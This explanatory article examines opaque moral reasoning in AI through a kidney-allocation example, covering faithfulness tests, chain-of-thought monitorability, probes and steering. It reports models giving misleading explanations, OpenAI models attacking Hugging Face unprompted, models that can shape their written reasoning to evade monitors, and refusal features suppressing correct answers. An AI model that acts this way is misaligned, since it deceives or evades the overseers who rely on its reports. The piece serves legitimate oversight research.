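# Opaque Moral Reasoning in Advanced AI: Transparency Requirements, Audits, Deployment Restrictions and Interfaces

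## What is opaque moral reasoning, and what can be done about it?

Moral reasoning is opaque when people cannot fully read, verify or follow how it reaches a verdict. Human judgment is often opaque too, but opacity has become a practical concern because language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, now give moral advice and make choices with moral weight. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news service, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. Yet nobody, including the developers, can fully trace how such a model gets from a moral question to its answer. Institutions that want to use these models can demand reasoning that people can read, or tolerate some opacity and control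 the systems by other means.

### One kidney, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two eligible patients, and asks a language model which should receive it. Patient A would gain about ten years of life from the transplant, has one dependent and has waited longer. Patient B would gain about twenty years and has no dependents. The model recommends Patient B, and the stated reason is that B would gain twice as many years.

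The hospital is invented, but the patients resemble a pair that Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) presented to twenty members of the US public in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants imagined being on a hospital committee on kidney allocation, and thought aloud about patients who differed in expected years gained, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Twelve of the twenty chose the patient in A's position. One participant who chose B based the choice on the years gained. One who chose A decided that everything else cancelled out and based the choice on time on the waiting list. Another chose A for the sake of the dependent, and added that they would not sleep well afterwards.

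They also disagreed about which factors should count at all. Most rejected working hours because they thought them medically irrelevant or thought it unfair to tie a kidney to productivity. They were divided on criminal history. Some wanted to leave out dependents because counting them disadvantages people without children. Almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being prompted.

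Real allocation also depends on clinical compatibility, logistics and regulation, as *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) notes of its own simplified patients. Leaving these factors out isolates the value judgment. Thoughtful people disagree about which of the two patients should get the kidney, so the hospital can't check the model's recommendation against an agreed answer. How the model reached the recommendation therefore matters a great deal.

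### Three kinds of opacity

The most familiar obstacle is *unread computation*. A language model converts the descriptions of the two patients into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces its answer a fragment of a word at a time. An engineer with access to the model can inspect every number and still not know which ones stand for years of life, or whether any stand for fairness. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers write of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the same team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding these mechanisms, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

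Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in the largest models. Much work would still remain before anyone could identify a moral judgment from those neurons. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert write in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) that researchers have traced causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. When no one has yet worked out how a model computes its verdicts, the remedy is to build better tools for examining the computation or to use a simpler model.

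*Unfaithful reasons* are a separate problem. The model's stated reason was the years B would gain, but its recommendation may have depended on B's drinking habits, or on the order in which the patients appeared. Henselmans and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. They took the text each model produced before its verdict and the justification it gave afterwards, and had another model classify the main type of argument in each, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. For every model whose reasoning they could score, the two types differed in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. This evidence is only suggestive. Both texts are outputs, so a mismatch doesn't show which one, if either, reflects the computation, and when a text contains several arguments, the mismatch may only reflect a change in emphasis. The hospital needs to test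 whether the stated reason affects the recommendation, by changing only B's expected years and checking whether the recommendation changes. A more detailed or eloquent explanation would not help, and might make the gap harder to notice.

Even when the stated reasons are faithful and relevant, they may be *reasons beyond people's grasp*, meaning that people can't follow them because there are too many or because they are unfamiliar. Participants in a study by Keswani and colleagues struggled with just six features. To cope, they ignored small differences, treated "one dependent" and "two dependents" as the same, or relied on a single feature. Models don't have to simplify in this way. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares scoring guides for moral problems and finds that those written by models contain at least 2.26 times as many distinct moral considerations as those written by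 people. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but it is harder to check. If the weight of each consideration can depend on each of the others, as some participants thought it should, a person checking six considerations has 15 pairs to think about, and that number rises to 91 with fourteen considerations.

Even a perfect tool for reading the computation would not solve this last problem, because the hospital would have an accurate record that nobody could understand. To follow the argument, people would need training, time, or a breakdown of it into steps they can check separately. Otherwise, they would need some other reason to rely on the verdict. A shorter explanation would be easier to follow but less faithful, since what it leaves out may have mattered to the verdict.

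*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), an older and well-known paper, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. Secrecy still matters. When Henselmans and colleagues ran their study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning only in encrypted form, and models from Anthropic and Google returned a summary. A contract or law could remove that barrier without any scientific advance.

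### Interpretability, explanation and justification

*Interpretability* means both the study of what a model computes internally and the degree to which people can understand it. An *explanation* is an account of why the model reached its verdict, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced that verdict. A *justification* consists of reasons that support the verdict, whether or not they caused the model to reach it. Usage varies. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) describes an influential convention that reserves "interpretability" for models simple enough for people to understand directly and "explainability" for accounts that a second model produces afterward.

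A verdict can have any of these without the others. Suppose the hospital replaces its language model with a single rule that gives the kidney to whoever will work more hours a week. Anyone can read the rule, and "B will work more hours" is a faithful explanation, yet most of the twenty participants would not have seen it as a justification. The language model might instead give a justification that is false as an explanation. If the order of the patients led it to choose B, its remark about twenty years doesn't explain the choice, but it is still a respectable justification, because many people think a kidney should go where it adds the most years of life.

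Some writers hold that a respectable justification is enough. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) point out that on many accounts in moral psychology, people act on intuition first and find reasons later, and that law and moral convention can ignore the original impulse if the act and the reasons meet public standards. They propose treating an opaque system as a kind of intuition and adding a separate component that looks for reasons complying with encoded legal and ethical rules. This component would block recommendations for which no acceptable reason exists. It would be much weaker in the case of Patients A and B, where acceptable reasons exist on both sides. A model with a hidden bias towards one group of patients could pass every check if a reasonable person might have made each individual choice.

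### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May, one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter, "You can perform well but not understand."

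Dickerson and colleagues compared how people and nine language models, all now old, chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. When one patient was better in every respect, the models chose as nearly all people did. They also agreed with people on which types of patient should rank highest and lowest. But when each patient was better in some respects, several models followed one feature almost regardless of the rest. Two versions of DeepSeek always favoured the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker. People usually put age first too, but would choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had serious health problems. A hospital that tested only the easy pairs would have seen excellent results and missed that some models were using such a crude rule.

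The models' choices also understated how much people disagree. Across 14 pairs of patients, people picked the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, while the models did so 0.2 to 6 percent of the time. The models also rarely chose a coin flip when the researchers offered one. Dickerson and colleagues worry that such decisiveness makes one defensible option look authoritative and so harder to contest.

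Behaviour alone can be evidence that a model lacks moral competence. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine leading models three simulated jobs, each with a moral dilemma. In one, the model could stop a chemical leak only by overriding an instruction to wait. They reworded each scenario while keeping every morally relevant fact the same. In the most extreme case, the rewording changed the rate at which a model chose a given action by 99 percentage points, so something other than the moral facts evidently affected its choice. It is harder to infer competence from consistent verdicts, because a verdict that stays the same under every rewording may still depend on an irrelevant feature that the rewording left in place.

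Researchers disagree about how much of this amounts to a general failing. May does not think that current systems have moral competence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* accepts that deep questions remain about performance and competence, but argues that recent papers have overstated the empirical case that models reason badly. The dispute continues because the models' reasoning is opaque, and both sides are drawing conclusions about it from the models' outputs.

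### From written rules to learned behaviour

Machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave morally, began with much interest in what Vijayaraghavan and Badea call top-down agents, which start from explicit principles such as those of utilitarianism. A top-down program for allocating kidneys might give priority to the patient with more years to gain and, where the difference is small, to the one who has waited longer. Opacity hardly arises in such a program, because the rule it applies causes its verdict, faithfully explains it and, if the rule is a good one, justifies it.

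Keswani and colleagues doubt that any feasible number of rules could cover all possible moral situations. Bottom-up agents learn from examples instead, and hybrid agents combine the two approaches. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers asked people how a self-driving car should choose between harming its passengers and harming pedestrians, and others then trained programs to predict the answers. Many programs of this generation multiplied each feature of a case by a weight and added up the results. People could still read the weights, but the kidney interviews showed that such a sum fits human judgment poorly. Participants used cut-offs and let the importance of one feature depend on another.

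Language models took the bottom-up approach much further. They pick up moral language and habits of judgment from their training text, and developers then adjust their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, brings back written principles to guide the training. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of Anthropic's public texts from September 2026, describes how the company now uses such principles to rank examples and assess behaviour, and how many of its own moral judgments are already built into the choice of principles, prompts and labels. These documents show what the developer was aiming for, but the model does not execute them line by line like a program, so Patient A cannot learn from them which principle, if any, decided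 the case.

### Two broad responses

One response is a *transparency requirement*, a rule that a system may be built or used only if people can read its reasoning, or have it explained to them, to a stated standard. The hospital might then have to use a scoring formula that the transplant committee can check by hand instead of the language model. The standard can vary, and Vijayaraghavan and Badea propose minimum levels of interpretability for different types of agent.

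The other response is to accept that some of the reasoning will stay opaque and govern the system from outside. An *audit* is a structured examination of a system, its developer or its use against a stated standard. An auditor could run thousands of pairs of patients through the model, varying features that should make no difference. *Deployment restrictions* limit where, how widely or with what permissions a system may be used, so the hospital might let the model prepare cases for the committee but never rank patients. The *interface* is what people use to receive verdicts and to question, approve or reject them. It could show the doctor the best case for each patient before any recommendation. The twenty participants leaned towards this sort of arrangement. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and seventeen wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

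Each response suits some kinds of opacity better than others. An auditor doesn't need to read any of the computation to discover that rewording flips the verdict, but that finding gives Patient A no reason for the decision. A rule that makes the computation visible does little to help a committee faced with ninety-one interacting pairs of considerations. The responses can be combined, and in practice they overlap. A transparency requirement needs an audit to check compliance, and auditors can use whatever partial readings of a model exist. Lindsey describes monitoring methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly for signs of unwanted behaviour, and the same team no longer treats a full account of the model as its main goal.

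## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached a moral verdict?

The text a model writes before its answer is evidence of how it decided, and sometimes good evidence, but it isn't a record of the computation. Suppose the hospital's model writes two pages about Patients A and B before it recommends B. The pages weigh B's ten extra years of life against A having a dependent and a longer wait. A transplant committee could easily mistake them for a record of how the model decided.

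### Why models write before they answer

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass through its layers, a limit that researchers call its depth. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, models get around this limit by writing down the result of each step and using it as input for the next. Developers strengthen this behaviour through reinforcement learning, often by rewarding the model when its final answer is right. This training favours written steps that lead to rewarded answers, whether or not they describe the computation accurately.

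When a task is too long for a model to complete in one pass, the later steps depend on what it wrote down in the earlier ones, so its written reasoning shows part of the actual work. Hashim reports that OpenAI caught misbehaviour in a model during training by monitoring its written reasoning. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. According to Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, noted that the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues for this kind of monitoring. It also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may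 be fragile.

Written reasoning is less likely to show how a model reached a moral verdict than how it solved a hacking or mathematics problem. Choosing between two patients takes one word, and a model may be able to settle on that word in a single forward pass. Any reasoning it writes beforehand would then be an argument for a choice it could have made anyway. For a longer task, such as ranking a whole waiting list under several constraints, the written reasoning would probably show more of how the model reached its answer.

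### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers don't have access to the true explanation for a model's verdict, so they test whether its stated explanation is faithful by changing something and observing what happens.

The best-known method is to plant a cue. Researchers might add a remark that the chief surgeon favours Patient B, find the cases in which the model switches to B, and check whether its reasoning mentions the surgeon. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models gave fluent reasons that misrepresented what had driven their answers. Other researchers change a word or concept in the question and check whether the explanation reflects its influence on the answer. Other tests alter the written reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short. If the model still picks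 B without most of that reasoning, the reasoning probably had little effect on its choice.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that several of these methods are becoming less useful. Newer models seldom follow planted cues, and when a model ignores the surgeon's remark, researchers have nothing to check. Tests that look for mistakes in the reasoning have the same weakness, because better models make fewer mistakes. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the company admitted that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

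These tests are also better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones, because an explanation that mentions the surgeon may still omit the order of the patients.

### Principled language and ordinary choices

To examine moral explanations directly, Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. They asked each question in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then sorted more than 600 responses using the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg.

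| Stage | What the reasoning appeals to | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Rights and social contracts | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | about 5% |

The models wrote at stage 5 or 6 in 86 percent of responses, compared with roughly 20 percent for people. Size made little difference, and even Ministral 8B, the smallest of the thirteen, averaged 5.17. The wording of the request had no significant effect. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 on the dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem, whereas people tend to shift between stages depending on the situation.

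Kasat and colleagues propose that the models have learned the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development it normally reflects. They call this "moral ventriloquism" and attribute it to training that rewards answers people find ethically appropriate. The uniform language fits that hypothesis, but it also fits a model that reasons well and has no reason to argue from fear of punishment. Kasat and colleagues treat the steady stage scores as a sign that the models aren't responding to the particular problem, but a stage is a coarse label, and two very different arguments about rights can both be scored as stage 5. The type of training a model received also had no significant independent effect on its stage, so the experiment gives little direct support to the proposed cause.

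The comparison between the models' reasons and their choices is more relevant to faithfulness. The two were broadly aligned for most models, but a subset argued at stage 5 or 6 while choosing actions that Kasat and colleagues judged more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, two models trained specifically to reason.

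This is a warning sign rather than proof of unfaithfulness. Kohlberg's scheme grades the reasons for a choice more than the choice itself, and a person can defend stealing the drug, or refusing to steal it, at almost any stage. Calling a choice "stage 4" therefore takes an extra judgment, and a different judgment might shrink the gap. A mismatch also doesn't show what produced the choice. The hospital can draw a more modest lesson from these results. The model appeals to human dignity almost by default, so such an appeal in its explanation carries little information about this particular decision.

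### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Mayne and colleagues started instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should make readers better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. If the hospital model's stated reason for choosing B is the years gained, a reader would expect it to choose A once A has more years to gain, and can check whether it does.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. Examples include whether a patient has diabetes and whether an employee will leave a company. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a related question that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers drew the related questions from real data to keep them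 plausible.

Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, they gain 5 points out of a possible 20, and NSG is 25 percent. A score of 100 percent means the explanations made prediction perfect, zero means they did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate.

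All 18 models had a positive overall NSG, between 11.0 and 36.5 percent. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. This is evidence against dismissing such text as uninformative.

The fact that explanations help predictors is weaker evidence that models report their own inner workings. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Predictors did better with the original by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, depending on the model family, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the substitute explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so another model could have guessed most of the helpful information from the question and the answer.

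NSG, the net share of prediction errors that explanations removed, was lowest on moral questions. Averaged across models, it was 42.8 percent on the diabetes task and 6.0 percent on Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas derived from the experiment on self-driving cars.

One exchange with GPT-5.2 shows how an explanation can fail. The model was asked about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again spared the women but broke the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Across all the datasets, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and for the leading models the figure was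 around 7 percent.

Mayne and colleagues do not settle why the results for moral questions were so poor. Perhaps moral explanations are too general. A reader can learn from "Her blood glucose is high" which measurement mattered and in which direction, whereas "Every life has equal worth" is compatible with either choice in many dilemmas. The results from Kasat and colleagues make this more plausible, because if nearly every answer comes with the same lofty principles, those principles can't help a reader distinguish one choice from another.

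Alternatively, training may have taught models to leave out reasons that people would find objectionable, such as a preference for saving women. Mayne and colleagues note that Matton and colleagues had also found models less faithful on ethical issues, but Mayne and colleagues' own data support this explanation only slightly. In the moral dilemmas, changing the social value of the people at risk made a thoroughly misleading explanation only about 10 percent more likely. In an income-prediction task, sex, race and age made no difference, while education and occupation did. They conclude that models mostly have difficulty explaining how they use the factors that matter most to a task, and are less likely to be obscuring bias.

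Unstable answers may also contribute. No explanation can make a model predictable if the model answers the same question differently each time, as it is likely to do on close moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions many times with two of the models and found that this inconsistency capped the achievable NSG at 77.8 percent for one and 91.0 percent for the other. Both models scored about 35 percent, so instability explains only part of the overall shortfall, though it could explain more on moral questions.

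Some of the gap may come from the format of Moral Machines, which has a different structure from the other datasets and which Mayne and colleagues had to process separately. Its dilemmas about who should die in a crash also represent only a narrow range of moral questions, and a model might explain itself better when asked whether to report a colleague's mistake. For now, the hospital has reason to trust a model's account of a moral choice less than its account of a diagnosis.

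### Legibility, coverage and monitorability

Written reasoning can also be hard to follow or incomplete, whether or not it is faithful. *Legibility* is how well a reader can follow it, and *coverage* is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer it contains. Another language model can grade both from the question, the written reasoning and the answer. Reasoning that scores well on both can still be unfaithful. For example, a model might pick Patient B because B came second on the form, but write two clear pages that lead step by step to B for other reasons.

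Coverage is particularly hard to judge in moral cases. The text might list B's extra years, A's dependent and A's longer wait, and then conclude "therefore B". It would include every fact but not explain why the years outweigh the rest, and a grader that shares the model's priorities may not notice the omission.

Safety researchers often ask for less than a full explanation. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor, usually another model, needs only enough information to catch a particular problem.

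OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and its conference version, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe three types of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the input and check whether a monitor can detect from the written reasoning that the change affected the answer. A process test checks whether the monitor can identify how the model reached its answer. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can detect a feature of the result, such as a harmful flaw. The researchers found that monitors reading the written reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. They described leading models as "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

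A hospital could use this kind of monitor to look for signs that the model had considered a patient's religion. Even if the monitor detected such signs reliably, the committee might still not know why the model gave ten years of life more weight than a dependent.

### Is the written evidence thinning?

Several recent findings suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) uses two indirect measures. The first is how well a model reasons without writing any steps down. The better it does this, the less of its reasoning it has to write down. The second is controllability, or how far the model can control what its written reasoning looks like. Text that a model can shape at will is less trustworthy as evidence.

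Both measures can move in the wrong direction as developers improve their models. Base models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and so do models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. The researchers call the two measures imperfect, but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

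The finding on perplexity matters most, because the first stage of training teaches a model to predict text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently make models more able to work without written reasoning. If that holds, a developer that improves its model would also make the model's reasoning less readable, even without intending to. Models can already reach some short moral verdicts without writing out their reasoning, and they would become able to do the same with longer deliberations that they currently write down.

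The evidence on controllability is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported scores of only 0.1 to 15.4 percent on its test and judged that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that time. It also found that control decreased with additional post-training, the stages of training that follow the first. But by November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning, normally one of those stages, could increase control. The effect may depend on the kind of post-training.

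Evidence from outside the companies is consistent with OpenAI's November conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports on AISI's pre-release tests of leading models, finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, turned this research question into a public dispute. Two days earlier, *The Information* had reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra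 than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique much further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning, and that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could not do much in one pass, so Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Pachocki also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but the company did not intend this.

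OpenAI's own November results support part of each side's case. Pachocki expected difficulties unrelated to architecture, and the link between better text prediction and reasoning without written steps is one. But the results also show that some changes in architecture add to the problem. OpenAI's intent matters to whether it broke a norm, but whatever the intent, a committee trying to understand a verdict has less written reasoning to read. The comparison with GPT-4 is less reassuring for moral questions than for mathematics, because GPT-4 could already choose between two patients without writing out its reasoning.

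Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI did report on this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has more than 25 pages on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by AISI.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. It is uncertain whether the method would help with moral verdicts, because reasoning that predicts "Patient B" more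 reliably may still omit the consideration that led the model to that answer. To find out, researchers would need to repeat a test like the gender swap.

### Encrypted and summarised reasoning

Even informative reasoning is of little use to people who can't see it. Developers can read everything their models write, but customers and independent researchers often can't. For example, Henselmans and colleagues got only encrypted text or summaries from three leading developers.

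When the reasoning is encrypted, the hospital sees only the recommendation and any explanation the model gives with it. If the reasoning dwelt on Patient B's drinking and the explanation left it out, the hospital would not find out. The hospital also could not run its own monitor on the reasoning, grade its legibility and coverage, or review it after a complaint from Patient A. It would have to ask the provider, whose product is in question.

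A summary gives the hospital something to read, but it may not reflect the written reasoning, which itself may not reflect the computation. Summaries also tend to omit hesitation and rejected alternatives, which are often what a committee most needs in a moral case. If the model's reasoning wavered between the patients and barely favoured B, a three-sentence summary about years of life would make the conclusion look firm.

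Developers have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models. Keeping it partly private may also improve safety, because a company that shows raw reasoning to every user will be tempted to train it to look presentable, and presentable reasoning may reveal less. This safety argument counts against publishing the reasoning to everyone, but not against letting a few independent evaluators read it.

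*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues for such access and for publishing four indicators: how natural the written reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclose some of this information, but none covers all four indicators.

Outsiders can still test a model's behaviour if the provider doesn't let them read its written reasoning. The hospital can vary the patients' details, or use the model's final explanation to predict its next hundred choices and count how many predictions are wrong. If the predictions fail, the hospital will know that the explanation was misleading, but it won't be able to look for the real reason in the written reasoning.

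## What can be learned from a model's internal activity?

Researchers can examine a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers inside it, even when it writes nothing before its answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the term for general readers. Activations can show that a model represents a consideration, and experiments that alter them can show that the consideration affects its answers. To explain a moral verdict, researchers would need both kinds of evidence from more than one case.

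### What the hospital would have to show

Suppose Patient B's file also records that B runs a large company, and Patient A suspects that the model favoured B for this reason. The hospital says the model recommended B on medical grounds, because B would gain twenty years of life.

To settle this, researchers would look for a representation of the years gained, meaning a pattern in the activations that varies with that number. They would then alter the pattern to see whether the recommendation changes, and do the same for B's social status. If the hospital is right, the recommendation should change when they alter the pattern for years gained but not when they alter the one for status. They would also have to repeat the experiment with other patients, other wordings and real hospital records, because a result for one pair of patients may depend on something peculiar to that pair.

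Finding a representation of social status in the model would not prove Patient A right, because a model that has processed B's file will probably represent much of what is in it, including information that doesn't affect its output.

### Reading a consideration with a probe

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that researchers train to detect one piece of information in a model's activations. To build a probe for social status, they would run several thousand patient files through the model, record the activations at one layer and label each file as high or low status. They would then fit this formula:

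p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, *b*. The function σ converts the total into *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the patient has high status. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the estimates match the labels, and the researchers then test the probe on files not used in training. They keep the formula simple because a more powerful one might itself derive the patient's status from scattered clues, which would reveal little about the model.

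An accurate probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies status, such as good health if the high-status patients in the training files were healthier. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the model may hold the information at another layer or in a more complicated form.

### Changing a consideration

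To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activations and observe what happens to the answer. A common method is *steering*. The researchers take the average activations for files that describe high-status patients and subtract the average for files that are identical except for status. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, which they add to the activations while the model is deciding:

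h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the change. If a negative α, which makes B look less important, switches the recommendation to A, the result supports Patient A's suspicion.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used an intervention of this kind to study how a model withholds answers. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the same as guessing. They found *features* in the model, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for harm interacted with features for refusal and kept the model's attention away from the correct option. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

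This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the researchers used their explanation to choose a change and the change had the effect they expected. They present the work as preliminary, however, and the choice between Patients A and B, unlike their questions, has no correct answer to restore. Researchers studying that choice would therefore have to decide beforehand what change in the recommendation would confirm their explanation.

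Interventions can mislead whether or not they have an effect. The list *v* might represent education or health along with status, and a large α can push activations to values that never occur in normal use. A consideration may also matter even if removing its representation seems to change nothing, because other parts of a network can compensate when researchers disable one part. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by the company's interpretability team, lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles to clean causal experiments.

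Results also fail to carry over to new cases. The Google DeepMind team had expected probes to work better on unfamiliar data if they used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations down into many separate features, but the probes mostly did not. The team also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss strategic deception. Similarly, a status probe trained on job titles might miss status indicated by a wealthy postcode.

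### Ethical frameworks inside two models

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) applied both probes and steering to moral reasoning. They drew 1,200 scenarios from three English-language benchmarks, which ask a model to choose the more moral of two actions, judge claims such as whether an excuse is reasonable, or rate behaviour from very bad to very good. Each model had to reason in four steps: identify the main moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgment.

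Another model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology (duties), act utilitarianism (total welfare), virtue ethics (character), contractualism (principles that no one could reasonably reject) and contractarianism (rules that self-interested people would agree to). The framework with the most points counted as dominant. Human annotators' scores were reasonably close to the model's, with an average similarity of 0.859, where 1 is a perfect match.

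In GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the dominant framework changed from one step to the next 55.4 to 57.7 percent of the time. Only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of the reasoning chains kept one framework throughout. The hospital's model might likewise begin with the equal worth of both patients and end with the total years of life saved. Such switching isn't necessarily a flaw, since restricting step-by-step reasoning to one framework lowered accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 percent in a separate experiment with six OpenAI models. The dominant framework typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a modest change of emphasis can count as a switch.

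Huang and colleagues could look inside only Llama and Qwen, whose internals are open to outside researchers. Their probe had five outputs instead of one:

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

*W* contains a row of weights for each framework, and softmax converts the five resulting scores into shares that add up to 1. The researchers compared these shares, ŷ, with the labelled shares, y, using a measure called KL divergence:

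D(y‖ŷ) = Σ yₖ log(yₖ / ŷₖ)

The sum runs over the five frameworks, and the result is zero when the two mixtures are identical. The researchers compared each probe with a baseline that used only the typical mixture for each step.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Most readable of 81 layers | 63 | 17 |
| Probe's error at that layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |
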